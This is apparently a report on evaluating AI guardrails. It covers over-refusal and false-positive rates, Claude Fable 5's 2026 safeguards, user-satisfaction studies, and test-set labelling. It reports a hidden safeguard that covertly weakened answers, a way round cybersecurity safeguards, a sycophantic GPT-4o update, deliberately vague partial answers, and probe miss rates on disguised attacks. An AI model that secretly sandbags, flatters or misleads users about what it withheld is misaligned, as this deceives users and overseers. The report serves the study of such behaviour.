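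A customer who asks the bank one question is in the top row. A coding agent that sends a request after every step of a long job may be near the bottom, so a guardrail that works well for the bank can make the coding agent unusable.

Real blocks aren't independent. Suppose 100 sessions of 100 requests contain five blocks in total, which is 0.05% of requests. If the blocks fall in five different sessions, 5% of sessions contain a block. If they all fall in one biology student's session, only 1% of sessions do, but that student is blocked five times. The formula therefore tends to overstate how many sessions contain a block and understate how many blocks each affected session contains.

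Fable's fallbacks also cluster because, according to Anthropic's help pages, a conversation stays on Opus after a fallback, and a user who switches back may trigger the classifier again since the original request is still in the conversation. If the tenth of 100 requests triggers the classifier and the user never switches back, Opus writes 91 of the 100 answers, while a log of classifier flags would show a rate of 1%.

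For the bank, the most useful of these figures is probably the share of customers who have a request wrongly blocked in a month, because it most closely tracks the number of phone calls. The bank has to calculate this share from the logs, because it can't be derived from the request rate or the session rate.

### Claude Fable 5, June to November 2026

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It announced that the model's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, and that most requests about biology and chemistry would go to Opus 4.8. Both statements can be true because few sessions involve biology, but the safeguards probably triggered in close to 100% of a biology teacher's sessions.

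Anthropic covered so much of biology because it was worried about well-resourced attackers and because its models had become better at real scientific work. In one test, the models predicted how genetic changes would affect the shell of a virus used in gene therapy, and they beat specialised protein models without any training for the task. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus. Anthropic later said waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the launch by weeks or months.

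In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi defends this choice by arguing that the practical alternative to getting Opus 5% of the time was getting it 100% of the time. This argument is persuasive for someone chatting in an app, who gets an Opus answer instead of a Fable one, but it is weaker when a block stops the work. In the MMLU test, which ran in the coding tool Claude Code, each block returned an error that could halt a larger job that Opus would have continued.

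Complaints began at once. Andrej Karpathy, who had joined Anthropic a month earlier, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy". *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) describes harmless requests that set off the classifiers and sessions that stopped partway through a task. The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* relays one user's report of a refusal in a session where the only message was "hello!", which would be a false positive by any definition if the report is accurate.

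The angriest complaints were about a safeguard against frontier AI development. When Fable 5 detected such work, it gave a deliberately weakened answer without telling the user. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the hidden loss of access appalling. Jeremy Howard of fast.ai objected that Anthropic could still use its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried. A more accurate classifier would not resolve Howard's objection, because he objects to the rule itself.

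Within two days Anthropic apologised and said that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8. It explained, as quoted in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026), that people can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so it has to be robust, which takes time. It said a hidden one can have a narrower target and fewer false positives. Anthropic concluded that it had made the wrong trade-off, while Willison would have preferred it to drop the restriction entirely.

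Anthropic's explanation plausibly accounts for the error rate, but the error rate doesn't measure most of the damage. A researcher who got a poor answer couldn't know whether Fable 5 had weakened it, so even people whose requests never triggered the hidden safeguard had reason to distrust the model. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* likewise treats the hidden safeguard as the damaging part, while accepting the visible biology and cybersecurity filters as frustrating but within Anthropic's rights.

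On 12 June the US government put export controls on Fable 5 after Amazon researchers found a way round its cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone. Anthropic said the method exposed only routine defensive work inside the safety margin, and that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. It still trained a new classifier, which blocks the method in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding and debugging more often. Access was restored on 1 July.

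If Anthropic's account is right, the new classifier added little direct protection in exchange for those extra false positives. The margin as a whole is easier to justify, because a minor jailbreak may reach only the probably harmless requests in it and not the dangerous ones beyond it. The new classifier may also have helped get the model back online, which mattered more to most users than a few wrongly flagged debugging requests.

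An update on 7 August cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. The new rules specify in detail which harmless uses are allowed, so questions about lab results, symptoms and schoolwork now mostly get through. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus, so Fable 5 remains unsuitable for professional drug development.

You can't tell from an 85% cut in fallbacks how many of the remaining ones are wrong. Suppose that of every 1,000 fallbacks at launch, 50 were for dual-use research that Anthropic means to block and 950 were for harmless requests. After the cut, 150 fallbacks remain. If the new classifier still catches all 50 dual-use requests, the other 100 fallbacks are wrong. Wrong fallbacks have dropped by 89%, from 950 to 100, but they still make up two thirds of the total.

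Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September. Its system card reports a wider safety margin for cybersecurity and fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. The card defines false positives as "uses the classifier is not intended to block". Anthropic intends to block requests that fall within the margin, so widening it need not add any false positives under this definition. The reported drop in false positives therefore doesn't establish that users were blocked less often.

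Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) gives a more useful figure: some users could see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. Part of the drop may come from a policy change, since Fable 5.1 lets everyone search source code for vulnerabilities. Axios also mentions 85% fewer biology interventions. This is probably the August figure again, because Fable 5.1 launched with Fable 5's biology safeguards. Treating it as a second 85% reduction would imply that only about 2% of the original fallbacks were left.

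The blocks also had a commercial cost. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of the blocks.

Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, keeps strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. Anthropic now directs organisations that do legitimate work in those fields to expanded verification programmes, where they can apply for the less restricted Mythos 5.2. Verification establishes who is asking, which the classifier can't determine from the message.

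The bank already has some of that information. A logged-in customer who reported a $200 scam this morning probably has an innocent reason to ask how scammers get hold of card details, so the guardrail could use a higher blocking threshold for her. But the scammer may be logged in to her account, and the higher threshold would then apply to the scammer too.

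## Quality as users perceive it

User-perceived quality is how good a system seems to its users, and teams measure it by asking people or by watching what they do. It can reveal faults that no test set contains, such as a refusal that sounds like an accusation. But it's weak evidence that a guardrail is well tuned, because it depends on who answers, what they notice and what they wanted. For example, a higher blocking threshold would probably please scammers as well as honest customers.

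### Six measures and their biases

| Measure | What the bank learns | Main bias |
|---|---|---|
| Survey | How customers rate the whole visit | Customers who gave up rarely fill it in |
| Thumbs up or down | The immediate reaction to one answer | Few people press either, and flattery earns a thumbs up |
| Pairwise vote | Which of two answers people prefer | Voters are often testing the models and have nothing at stake |
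| Randomised A/B test | What a change caused | It covers only the outcome the team chose, usually over a short period |
| Retention | Whether people come back | People also come back because they have no alternative, or to retry |
| Complaints | Details of failures that made someone angry | Nobody complains about a fault they didn't notice |

The survey's bias matters most for guardrails. Suppose 10,000 customers use the assistant in a month and the guardrail wrongly blocks 500 of them. Of the customers who get an answer, 85% are satisfied and 20% fill in the survey. Of the blocked customers, 10% are satisfied and only 4% fill it in, because most have already given up and phoned. The next month, the guardrail wrongly blocks 1,000:

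| Customers wrongly blocked | Survey responses | Satisfied, according to the survey | Satisfied, among all customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1,920 | 84.2% | 81.3% |
| 1,000 | 1,840 | 83.4% | 77.5% |

Real satisfaction fell by nearly 4 points, but the survey result fell by less than 1. The bank can correct for this because its logs show which customers the guardrail blocked. In the first month, 95% of customers got an answer and 5% didn't, so the weighted figure is 0.95 × 85% + 0.05 × 10%, or about 81%. But only 20 blocked customers responded, so the bank would be wise to phone a random sample of those who didn't.

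Satisfaction can even rise because dissatisfied users leave. If 850 of 1,000 regular users are satisfied and 60 of the others stop using the assistant, satisfaction rises from 85% to about 90% although the assistant hasn't improved. Refusals may also change what the remaining users ask. In the model presented in *User preferences for large language model refusals* (Kireyev and Vitorino, 2025), refusals affect both which LLM people choose and whether they send it risky prompts.

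An A/B test avoids some of these problems by randomly assigning each customer to one of two versions. The bank should keep each customer on the same version rather than assign each message separately, since someone who has just been blocked may rate the next answer harshly. It should also include everyone it assigned in the results, even those who left.

Comparing ratings before and after a change is riskier. For *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) repeatedly sent several models the same texts on 421 topics. GPT-4.1's refusals of Israel-related content rose substantially in August 2025, without any announcement. If a bank builds on another company's model, a similar unannounced change could coincide with the bank's own update, and its effects could be wrongly attributed to that update.

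Complaints are useful for finding individual failures, but they miss anything users can't see, such as Fable 5's hidden safeguard.

### How many people leave after a refusal

A simple comparison of retention between refused and answered users is misleading, even though retention seems more objective than a survey. People who send risky requests tend to leave sooner whatever the model replies. In logs from Koala-13b, an open model from 2023, refused users were 21 percentage points less likely to continue. Adjusting for what users had asked reduced the gap to 3 points.

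That adjustment comes from *RAW* ("Refusal Aversion in the Wild"; Kireyev, 2026). The method relies on language models choosing their words partly at random, so that the same model sometimes refuses a request and sometimes answers it. For example, one request for a violent speech by a gangster appears twice in the logs of the open model Vicuna-13b. The model refused one user, who left, and answered the other, who carried on.

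The method has these steps:

1. Take the conversations whose first message has at least a slight risk score from a moderation tool.
2. Have a language model label each first reply as a refusal or not.
3. Record whether the user sends another message.
4. Use the content and risk score of the first message to predict how likely each refused user would have been to continue after an answer.
5. Subtract that prediction from what the user did, and average the differences over all refused conversations.

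If a user had a predicted 29% chance of continuing but left, they contribute −0.29 to the average. Another term corrects the predictions based on how they compare with answered conversations, giving more weight to those that resemble the refused ones.

Kireyev applied this to 15 models in two public collections of chat logs from 2023 to 2025. Some models appear with more than one kind of traffic, and 13 combinations had enough data for a reasonably precise estimate. In seven of them, refusals clearly reduced the share of users who continued:

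| Model and traffic | Change in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023, risky requests | −17.4 | −28.3 to −6.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023, risky requests | −13.4 | −19.7 to −7.1 |
| Vicuna-33b | −11.9 | −16.0 to −7.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, January 2024, risky requests | −9.8 | −14.8 to −4.9 |
| GPT-4o, general traffic | −7.6 | −12.6 to −2.7 |
| Vicuna-13b | −7.1 | −12.7 to −1.4 |
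| GPT-4o, risky requests | −2.9 | −4.4 to −1.5 |

Even for general traffic, the estimate uses only first messages with some risk score. The other six estimates, including the one for Koala-13b, were compatible with no effect.

The two GPT-4o rows come from the same version of the model on the same platform, so how much a refusal hurts perceived quality depends partly on who is asking. These users were mostly enthusiasts and testers, and the models are old, so a bank shouldn't use any of the figures. It could run the method on its own logs, and labelling would cost about $0.30 per 1,000 conversations.

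The estimates could still be wrong if something other than the first message's content and risk score affects both whether the model refuses and whether the user leaves. For six of the 13 combinations, such a factor could overturn the result only if it at least tripled the odds of a refusal. When Kireyev used a different model to label refusals, the Vicuna-13b effect was no longer statistically significant.

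Users can also continue a conversation without being satisfied, and a retention chart would still count their messages as engagement. The estimate for GPT-3.5 Turbo was +8.2 points, though its interval ran from −5.9 to +22.2. Kireyev found that 41% of these users' follow-up messages after a refusal were empty, and 78% of the rest retried or escalated the refused request. The empty messages made the model try again, and it often produced the content it had just refused to provide.

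A bank has the opposite problem too, because a customer who gets a complete answer has no reason to write again. A better outcome to measure would be whether she phones the call centre within a day. The method also needs a system that sometimes refuses and sometimes answers the same message, but many guardrails give identical messages identical scores. In that case, the bank could compare customers whose messages scored just above the threshold with those whose messages scored just below it. The two groups should be similar except that the guardrail blocked one of them.

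Kireyev also cites an earlier study of a banking chatbot, in which a single failure to make progress preceded about 45% of long-term abandonments. That suggests customers give a bank's assistant few chances, but it doesn't prove that the failures drove them away, since customers who stayed may have had the same experience.

### Five ways to respond to a doubtful request

Logs show whether people leave, but a controlled experiment can vary how the system refuses. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025), 480 people in the US rated eight exchanges each, 3,840 in total. Every request looked harmless, such as "What methods are commonly used to prevent network intrusions?" The researchers gave the participant a motive for asking, which in this example was either to strengthen a company's network or to break into one.

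GPT-4o had written five kinds of response in advance:

- Direct refusal declines without elaborating.
- Explanation-based refusal declines and gives a reason.
- Redirection declines but offers related, safer information.
- Partial compliance gives general information without usable details, and doesn't mention that anything is missing.
- Full compliance answers the question.

Each participant saw every kind of refusal once and four full answers. For half of the participants, the chatbot answered the benign requests and refused the malicious ones, and for the other half it did the reverse. (The study counts partial compliance as a refusal.) They rated each response on scales from 1 to 7. The published regression results imply these averages:

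| Response | Satisfaction, benign motive | Satisfaction, malicious motive | Transparency, both motives | Frustration, both motives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.4 | 2.3 |
| Partial compliance | 4.1 | 4.1 | 4.4 | 3.4 |
| Explanation-based refusal | 2.5 | 3.1 | 4.3 | 4.6 |
| Redirection | 2.7 | 2.9 | 3.6 | 4.6 |
| Direct refusal | 1.7 | 2.4 | 2.7 | 5.2 |

Zheng and colleagues report that partial compliance reduced negative perceptions by more than half compared with direct refusal. This figure refers to the extra frustration relative to a full answer, which was 2.85 points for direct refusal and 1.11 for partial compliance. The frustration score itself was about a third lower with partial compliance.

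The malicious column is the most important for anyone tuning a guardrail. Participants playing someone with bad intentions rated their satisfaction at 5.4 when the chatbot helped and 2.4 when it flatly refused. They also rated full compliance as more ethically appropriate than a direct refusal, at about 5.8 against 4.1. If a bank chose its guardrail threshold by either rating, the chatbot would therefore help people trying to steal.

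The participants' ratings barely depended on the motive, which is the most important finding for guardrail design. But the participants were only playing a role, and the researchers couldn't check how seriously they took it. The researchers had also screened every response for harmful content, so nobody rated a real guide to breaking into a network, and the result doesn't show that people approve of answers that do serious damage.

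Zheng and colleagues also conclude that people with malicious motives react more negatively to refusals than people with benign ones. This conclusion rests on a regression with eleven coefficients for only ten combinations of motive and response, so the data can't determine those coefficients separately. The averages don't have this problem, and they show the opposite for all three open refusals. They suggest that refusals annoy people more when they asked for a good reason, as one would expect.

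### Seeming to help

Partial compliance has an honesty problem, even though it looks like an easy improvement for the bank. The study defines it as a response that appears cooperative but is "deliberately vague, ambiguous, or incomplete", and GPT-4o was instructed not to say that its response was limited. Participants rated it about as transparent as a refusal that gave its reasons, but they didn't know that anything was being withheld, so they had little reason to rate it lower.

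Suppose the woman who lost $200 asks how to dispute the payment, and the guardrail wrongly treats her as a possible fraudster. A partial answer might tell her that banks have dispute procedures and that the outcome depends on timing and evidence. She might rate it four out of seven, think she had her answer and miss the 60-day deadline. A flat refusal would annoy her more, but she would know to phone the bank.

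Partial answers have a reasonable defence, since general information about network security is useful to an honest person and gives a burglar very little, and people often soften a refusal out of politeness. The experiment can't separate the value of the information from the effect of hiding the refusal. It would have needed a sixth response that gave the same general information and stated plainly what it left out. Redirection comes closest, but it offers information on a related topic instead of the one asked about, so its lower score doesn't settle the question.

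OpenAI's safe-completions are a more open version of the same idea. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes training a model to be as helpful as it can while keeping its output within the safety policy. Older training mostly taught models to comply or refuse based on the request alone. With safe-completions, a model can answer a borderline question in general terms. When OpenAI introduced the method with GPT-5, it said it had also trained the model to explain its refusals and suggest safe alternatives.

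That makes safe-completions easier to defend than the partial compliance in the experiment. But a general answer that doesn't mention what it omits would raise the same objection, even if the training never aimed at vagueness. The bank can have reviewers measure the share of its partial answers that tell the customer something is missing and where to get it. It can also ask customers whether they think their answer was complete and compare their replies with the reviewers' verdicts.

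### Voters and LLM judges disagree about refusals

On Chatbot Arena, people vote on answers to requests they chose themselves. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analysed 49,938 of these votes. An 88% accurate classifier sorted the answers into types, including ethical and technical refusals. An ethical refusal cites harm, law or morality, and a technical refusal cites something the model can't do, such as looking up today's gold price.

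Ordinary answers won 36% of their comparisons, technical refusals 16% and ethical refusals 8%. Another 41% of the comparisons with an ethical refusal were ties. Ethical refusals won only 4% of the time against ordinary answers.

Voters were slightly more forgiving when the request was plainly bad. Ethical refusals won 11% of the time if OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged the request and 7% if it hadn't. For requests about illegal activities, they won 15% of the time. But 70% of the requests that drew an ethical refusal weren't flagged. Many involved jokes or cheating in video games, for example, so part of the penalty is probably a reasonable reaction to over-refusal. Arena voters choose to take part, and they may not resemble a bank's customers.

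Pasch (2025), in *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, then had two LLM judges decide the same comparisons:

| Who decides | Ethical refusals: wins | Ethical refusals: wins per loss | Technical refusals: wins per loss | Ordinary answers: wins per loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 8% | 0.16 | 0.35 | 1.09 |
| GPT-4o | 31% | 0.62 | 0.45 | 1.05 |
| Llama 3 70B | 27% | 0.46 | 0.37 | 1.09 |

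The rise in wins from 8% to 31% slightly overstates the disagreement, because the judges declared fewer ties than people did. The ratio of wins to losses is a fairer comparison, and for ethical refusals it was still three to four times as high with the judges as with people. The judges' verdicts on technical refusals were much closer to people's. Pasch's explanation is that developers trained these judges to favour safe behaviour, so they rate it highly in other models.

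Both judges are from 2024, and newer ones may differ. A bank that uses such a judge to compare two versions of its assistant may pick the one that refuses more, without noticing that the refusals raised its score. Correcting for a judge's errors requires separate error rates for refusals and ordinary answers. Zheng and colleagues found a related mismatch in reward models, which score answers during another model's training. Reward models often ranked partial compliance last, although people preferred it to every other kind of refusal.

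Neither voters' nor judges' ratings show the bank whether a refusal was right. A voter may dislike a refusal because it was unnecessary or because it correctly blocked the request, while a judge may like it because it was justified or only because it sounds responsible. The bank has to label each request under its policy first, then look at ratings separately for requests the model should have answered and requests it should have refused.

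### "Users are satisfied, so the system is well tuned"

One problem with this argument is that it assumes the satisfied users represent everyone. The survey example shows how easily that assumption fails when blocked customers don't respond. The argument is appealing because it replaces several awkward metrics with one that managers understand.

It also assumes that users can tell a good answer from a bad one and rate it accordingly. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* by showing each of 599 people responses to 18 questions on subjects such as health, law and finance. Some answers were true and others were false, and in four of the five groups the system declined to answer two or four of the questions.

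People rated the false answers about 0.8 points less accurate than the true ones on a scale from 1 to 5, but they were still more satisfied with false answers than with refusals. Satisfaction was about 0.75 points higher for true answers than for false ones, and about 1.9 points higher for answers in general than for refusals. People also didn't trust the system's other answers more when it refused some questions.

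Satisfaction ratings therefore reward guessing, just as plain accuracy does. If the bank trained its assistant to say "I don't know" when it was unsure about a deadline, the assistant's ratings might fall while customers lost less money. However, the participants had nothing to lose from a wrong answer. Someone who lost a refund because of a false deadline would presumably rate that answer much lower a few months later.

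That delay is a problem for the next assumption, that what pleases people now is good for them. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions, and OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that its offline evaluations had looked good and that users in its A/B tests seemed to like the model. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results.

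Even with sound randomisation, those A/B tests could show that users liked the new version better, but not that flattery was part of the reason. OpenAI had also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an additional reward in training, which it believes weakened the influence that had been holding flattery in check. Once a team trains a model on a rating, the rating partly measures how well the model has learned to get high ratings. OpenAI's release checks included no specific test for flattery. A bank could write one that presents its assistant with customers' bad plans, such as moving their savings to a stranger's account, and counts how often the assistant agrees.

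An experiment in Turkish high schools separates apparent benefit from real benefit more clearly. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Bastani, Bastani and colleagues split nearly a thousand students into three groups for maths practice. One group used a plain chat assistant based on GPT-4, another used a tutor version instructed to give hints from teachers instead of answers, and the control group used only its usual materials. All the students then took an exam without AI.

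| Help during practice | Practice scores, compared with control | Exam scores, compared with control |
|---|---|---|
| Plain assistant | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Tutor with hints | 127% higher | No clear difference |

The students with the plain assistant didn't report that they had learned less. In a satisfaction survey after the practice sessions, they would probably have favoured a tool that was making them worse at maths. (In the paper's title, "guardrails" means the instructions in the tutor's prompt, not a separate component that checks messages.) The experiment used a 2023 model in one school system, so the effect sizes may not carry over to other tutors. The bank could still use the same design to test whether customers who used its assistant can later recognise a scam message without it.

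User ratings would leave out the victims of misuse even if every user were better off. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, harmful intent hardly changed how much people liked a full answer, so higher satisfaction could simply mean that more users with harmful intent got what they wanted.

Finally, a high satisfaction score doesn't show that a setting is the best one. The two thresholds in the earlier example wrongly block 1% and 0.05% of allowed messages. If each customer sends one message, and being blocked cuts a customer's chance of being satisfied from 85% to 10%, overall satisfaction differs by only 0.7 percentage points between the two settings. An A/B test with 2,000 survey responses per setting would usually miss that difference. In a large enough survey, the looser setting would score higher than the stricter one, and having no guardrail would score highest, because every block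 lowers measured satisfaction while preventing harm doesn't raise it.

### What ratings measure well

User ratings are much more trustworthy when the decision to block stays the same and only the user's experience varies. Users are the best judges of whether a message was clear, the tone was insulting or the assistant was tiresome to use. A reviewer who knows the policy may find a refusal clear and not realise that it accused an innocent customer of fraud.

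Refusal messages are therefore a good subject for an A/B test. A team can compare two wordings of the same refusal without answering requests that the policy forbids. Testing a looser threshold means answering some of those requests, which is one reason Kireyev gives for avoiding such experiments.

Two studies suggest how to word refusals. Pasch found that longer ethical refusals won more votes, by 9 percentage points for each standard deviation of length, and that refusals closer to the wording of the request did slightly better. In Nahar and colleagues' experiment, adding a reason such as "I found conflicting information" raised satisfaction with a refusal from 1.23 to 1.91 out of 5 when the system declined two of 18 questions. When it declined four, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. Better wording can make users less dissatisfied with an occasional refusal, but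 it probably won't make up for a guardrail that blocks too often.

The reason given for a refusal also has to be true. Voters penalise technical refusals less than ethical ones, so a bank might improve its ratings by telling blocked customers that the assistant lacks some function, but it would be lying to them. "I can't discuss this in chat, but our fraud team can help you now on this number" is honest if bank policy rules out discussing the matter in chat and the fraud team is available on that number. The bank can compare this message with its current apology by asking blocked customers how they felt about the message they received and counting how many reached the fraud team.

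## Test sets, labels and how many cases are enough

The bank needs a test set of messages that people have labelled under its policy, because it can't work out from user ratings how often its guardrail is wrong. The measured error rates depend on which messages the bank picks, how well the labels fit the policy and how many messages there are.

### What a test set has to contain

| Kind of case | Example for the bank | What it tests |
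|---|---|---|
| Ordinary traffic | "When does my new card arrive?" | Wrong blocks in daily use |
| Hard negatives | A customer asks how skimmers work because she thinks she saw one | Wrong blocks near the edge of the policy |
| Clear violations | Someone wants a text message that tricks people into sharing their codes | Basic recall |
| Disguised violations | Someone wants the same text for "staff training", then asks how to send it to strangers | Recall on requests written to look innocent |
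| Long inputs and conversations | A customer pastes in a long email thread, or a chat turns harmful at the fifth message | Both kinds of error when the evidence is a small part of the text |
| Each language served | All of the above in Malay, and in Malay mixed with English | Both kinds of error for every group of customers |

Public over-refusal benchmarks can supply some hard negatives, but the bank will have to write its own about disputed payments.

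Each kind of case needs its own error rate. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, report results this way for guardrails that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Most of these guardrails are probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations instead of its text. The Google DeepMind team tested them on four kinds of harmless traffic and five kinds of attack. Here are two of the probes and an ordinary language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, with a prompt telling it to classify requests:

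| | Attention probe | Moving-average probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmless traffic wrongly flagged** | | | |
| Ordinary short prompts | 0.3% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary long prompts | 0.0% | 13.6% | 0.7% |
| Short hard negatives | 10.1% | 16.8% | 14.1% |
| Harmless conversations about security | 3.3% | 75.4% | 19.7% |
| **Attacks missed** | | | |
| Short attacks | 10.0% | 11.4% | 8.6% |
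| Long attacks | 87.9% | 1.7% | 6.1% |
| Attacks over several turns | 35.9% | 5.4% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks | 2.4% | 3.0% | 8.7% |
| Attacks rewritten as narratives | 43.4% | 14.2% | 20.7% |
| **Overall test error** | 3.5% | 8.6% | 2.0% |

The attention probe misses 88% of long attacks, but its overall error is only 3.5% because that figure is a weighted average in which long attacks count for little. The published scores match a weight of 50 for each of the two kinds of ordinary traffic and 2 for each of the other seven kinds. (The paper's formula gives misses a weight of 5, but that doesn't reproduce the scores.) Long attacks therefore carry 2/114 of the total weight, so missing 88% of them adds only 1.5 percentage points to the overall error.

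Weighting ordinary traffic heavily makes sense when attacks are rare. But fixed weights for the different attacks assume a fixed mix, and real attackers can switch to whichever format gets through. For a bank worried about determined fraudsters, the attack row with the worst result is more informative than the average across attacks.

Long and multi-turn test cases have to include harmless examples, because a test set containing only attacks can't measure false positives. The moving-average probe catches about 95% of attacks spread over several turns, the best result of the three, but it also flags three quarters of harmless conversations about security.

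Separate rates also help a team decide what to fix. The attention probe had been trained only on short prompts, but the test's long prompts from ordinary traffic averaged over 900,000 tokens. Adding long prompts to the training data cut the probe's miss rate on long attacks to 1.3%, but made training 22 times as expensive. Kramár and colleagues achieved a 3.0% miss rate without long training prompts by using a probe that scores short stretches of text and keeps the highest score.

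### Labels are judgments under a policy

Because policies differ, as the banking examples showed, labels from different datasets often don't fit together.

*Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (Mo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) combined 32,460 samples from nine public safety datasets and relabelled them under one list of 15 harm categories. Three language models from different companies labelled each sample, and people settled the 12,327 cases (38%) on which the models didn't fully agree. That 38% includes samples where the models disagreed only about the category, so they must have disagreed less often about whether a sample was unsafe.

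Llama Guard 3 8B correctly classified 70% of the relabelled test samples as safe or unsafe, and 88% after training on the new labels. Part of that gain probably came from learning the test's particular rules, in which case the original 70% partly reflected the difference between Llama Guard's own policy and the test's. A bank that runs an off-the-shelf guardrail on a public test has two such mismatches, because neither the guardrail nor the test follows the bank's policy.

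*CourtGuard* (2026) measures how a change of policy affects existing labels. The researchers looked at cases that their own guardrail flagged but that were labeled safe in a public dataset, and changed the label if three people all agreed that the content broke policies from MLCommons or OpenAI. They changed 14.7% of the labels in their sample of BeaverTails and 14.4% in ToxicChat. Their guardrail's accuracy on BeaverTails rose from 75% with the original labels to 89% with the new ones.

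That audit favours the guardrail that chose the cases, and the three people had read its reasoning before they decided. They also didn't check cases where the guardrail and the dataset made the same mistake. However, the correction also raised a competing method, in which several Llama judges vote, from 71% to 85% on the same data. The researchers say that many of the original labels were reasonable under a different policy.

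### How much people disagree

Even people who use the same policy disagree, and when violations are rare, the percentage of messages they label the same way hides how much. Suppose two reviewers at the bank label the same 1,000 messages. Both mark the same 20 as forbidden, and each marks another 20 that the other allows. They agree on 960 messages, or 96%, but on only a third of the 60 that at least one marked as forbidden. If one reviewer's labels were used as the correct answers, the other reviewer would have a recall of 50%.

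Cohen's kappa, the correction for chance agreement described earlier for LLM judges, is only 0.48 here. Krippendorff's alpha makes a similar correction for any number of reviewers. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found the same pattern in four real sets of texts where fewer than 14% of the labels were positive. People agreed more than 85% of the time, yet alpha was below 0.45. With only 100 texts per set, changing one label could shift alpha a lot. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) therefore reports raw agreement next to alpha and kappa. For a guardrail, it also makes sense to report how often the reviewers agree on the messages that at least one of them marked as forbidden.

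Agreement also varies with the material. In *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025), 17 people rated how harmful models' answers were. Alpha was 0.80 overall but ranged from 0.82 for GPT-4o's answers to 0.53 for Claude Sonnet 3.5's. *IndicSafe* (2026) compared GPT-4o's safety labels with those of human reviewers in South Asian languages. Kappa was 0.71 for harmful instructions and 0.56 for ambiguous prompts, a much larger gap than between Hindi (0.69) and Marathi (0.65). A bank that uses a language model to label its test set can expect the least reliable labels on hard negatives and disguised violations, where it most needs them to be right.

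### What disagreement does to a score

Wrong labels prevent even a perfect guardrail from scoring 100%. They also shrink the measured differences between guardrails, just as an LLM judge's errors shrink those between assistants. If 10% of labels are wrong, independently of the guardrail's own mistakes, a perfect guardrail scores 90%, one that is right 98% of the time scores 88.4% (0.98 × 0.9 + 0.02 × 0.1), and one that is right 90% of the time scores 82%. The last two differ by 8 points in true accuracy but only 6.4 in measured accuracy.

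*PolicyShiftGuard* (2026), a test for guardrails that check images, measures such a ceiling directly. People who hadn't seen the official labels matched 88% of them in one part of the test and 90% in the other. When shown the labels, annotators judged 95% of them reasonable. So some of the labels seem to be ones that people would accept but wouldn't always have chosen. A guardrail that scored 95% on this test might apply the policy better than people do, or might just have learned the labellers' habits.

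Wrong labels distort test results more when violations are rare. If 100 of 10,000 random messages break the policy, labellers might find all 100 but also mark 50 of the 9,900 allowed messages as forbidden, an error rate of only 0.5%. A perfect guardrail flags only the 100 real violations, but 150 messages are labelled as violations, so its measured recall is 67%.

The bank can reduce labeling errors by having two people label each difficult case separately and a third settle disagreements. It should then recheck every case the guardrail appears to get wrong and a random sample of those it appears to get right, because rechecking only the apparent errors can raise the score but can't lower it. It should put cases that the policy doesn't settle in a separate group, because they need to be resolved by rewriting the policy.

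### Public prompts and new ones

A guardrail may do well on a public test because its developers trained it on the same or very similar prompts. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guardrails on 1,445 prompts, 145 of them newly written. Qwen3Guard-8B classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. Accuracy also fell for the other eight models in the published comparison, by 6.5 to 45.6 percentage points.

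Young accepts that the drop doesn't prove the models had seen the public prompts. The new prompts were more subtle, and 135 of the 145 were harmful, whereas the public ones included hundreds of harmless conversations. A guardrail that flagged everything would have scored 93% on the new set. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of novelty from the effects of difficulty and the different share of harmful prompts.

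Young recommends judging guardrails mainly by how little their accuracy drops. That rule seems wrong to me for buyers, because the model with the smallest drop, Granite Guardian 3.2 5B, started at only 56% accuracy and fell to 50%.

A bank should compare guardrails by their recall on new violations and their false-positive rate on new harmless messages, regardless of their scores on public test sets.

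Holding back whole sources is another way to test this. Mo and colleagues trained guardrails on seven of their nine datasets. On unseen samples from those seven, Qwen3Guard-8B and Llama Guard 3 8B had almost the same F1 for unsafe content, 91% and 90%. On the other two datasets, Qwen3Guard scored 37% and Llama Guard 66%, a difference that a random split of the seven training datasets would not have shown.

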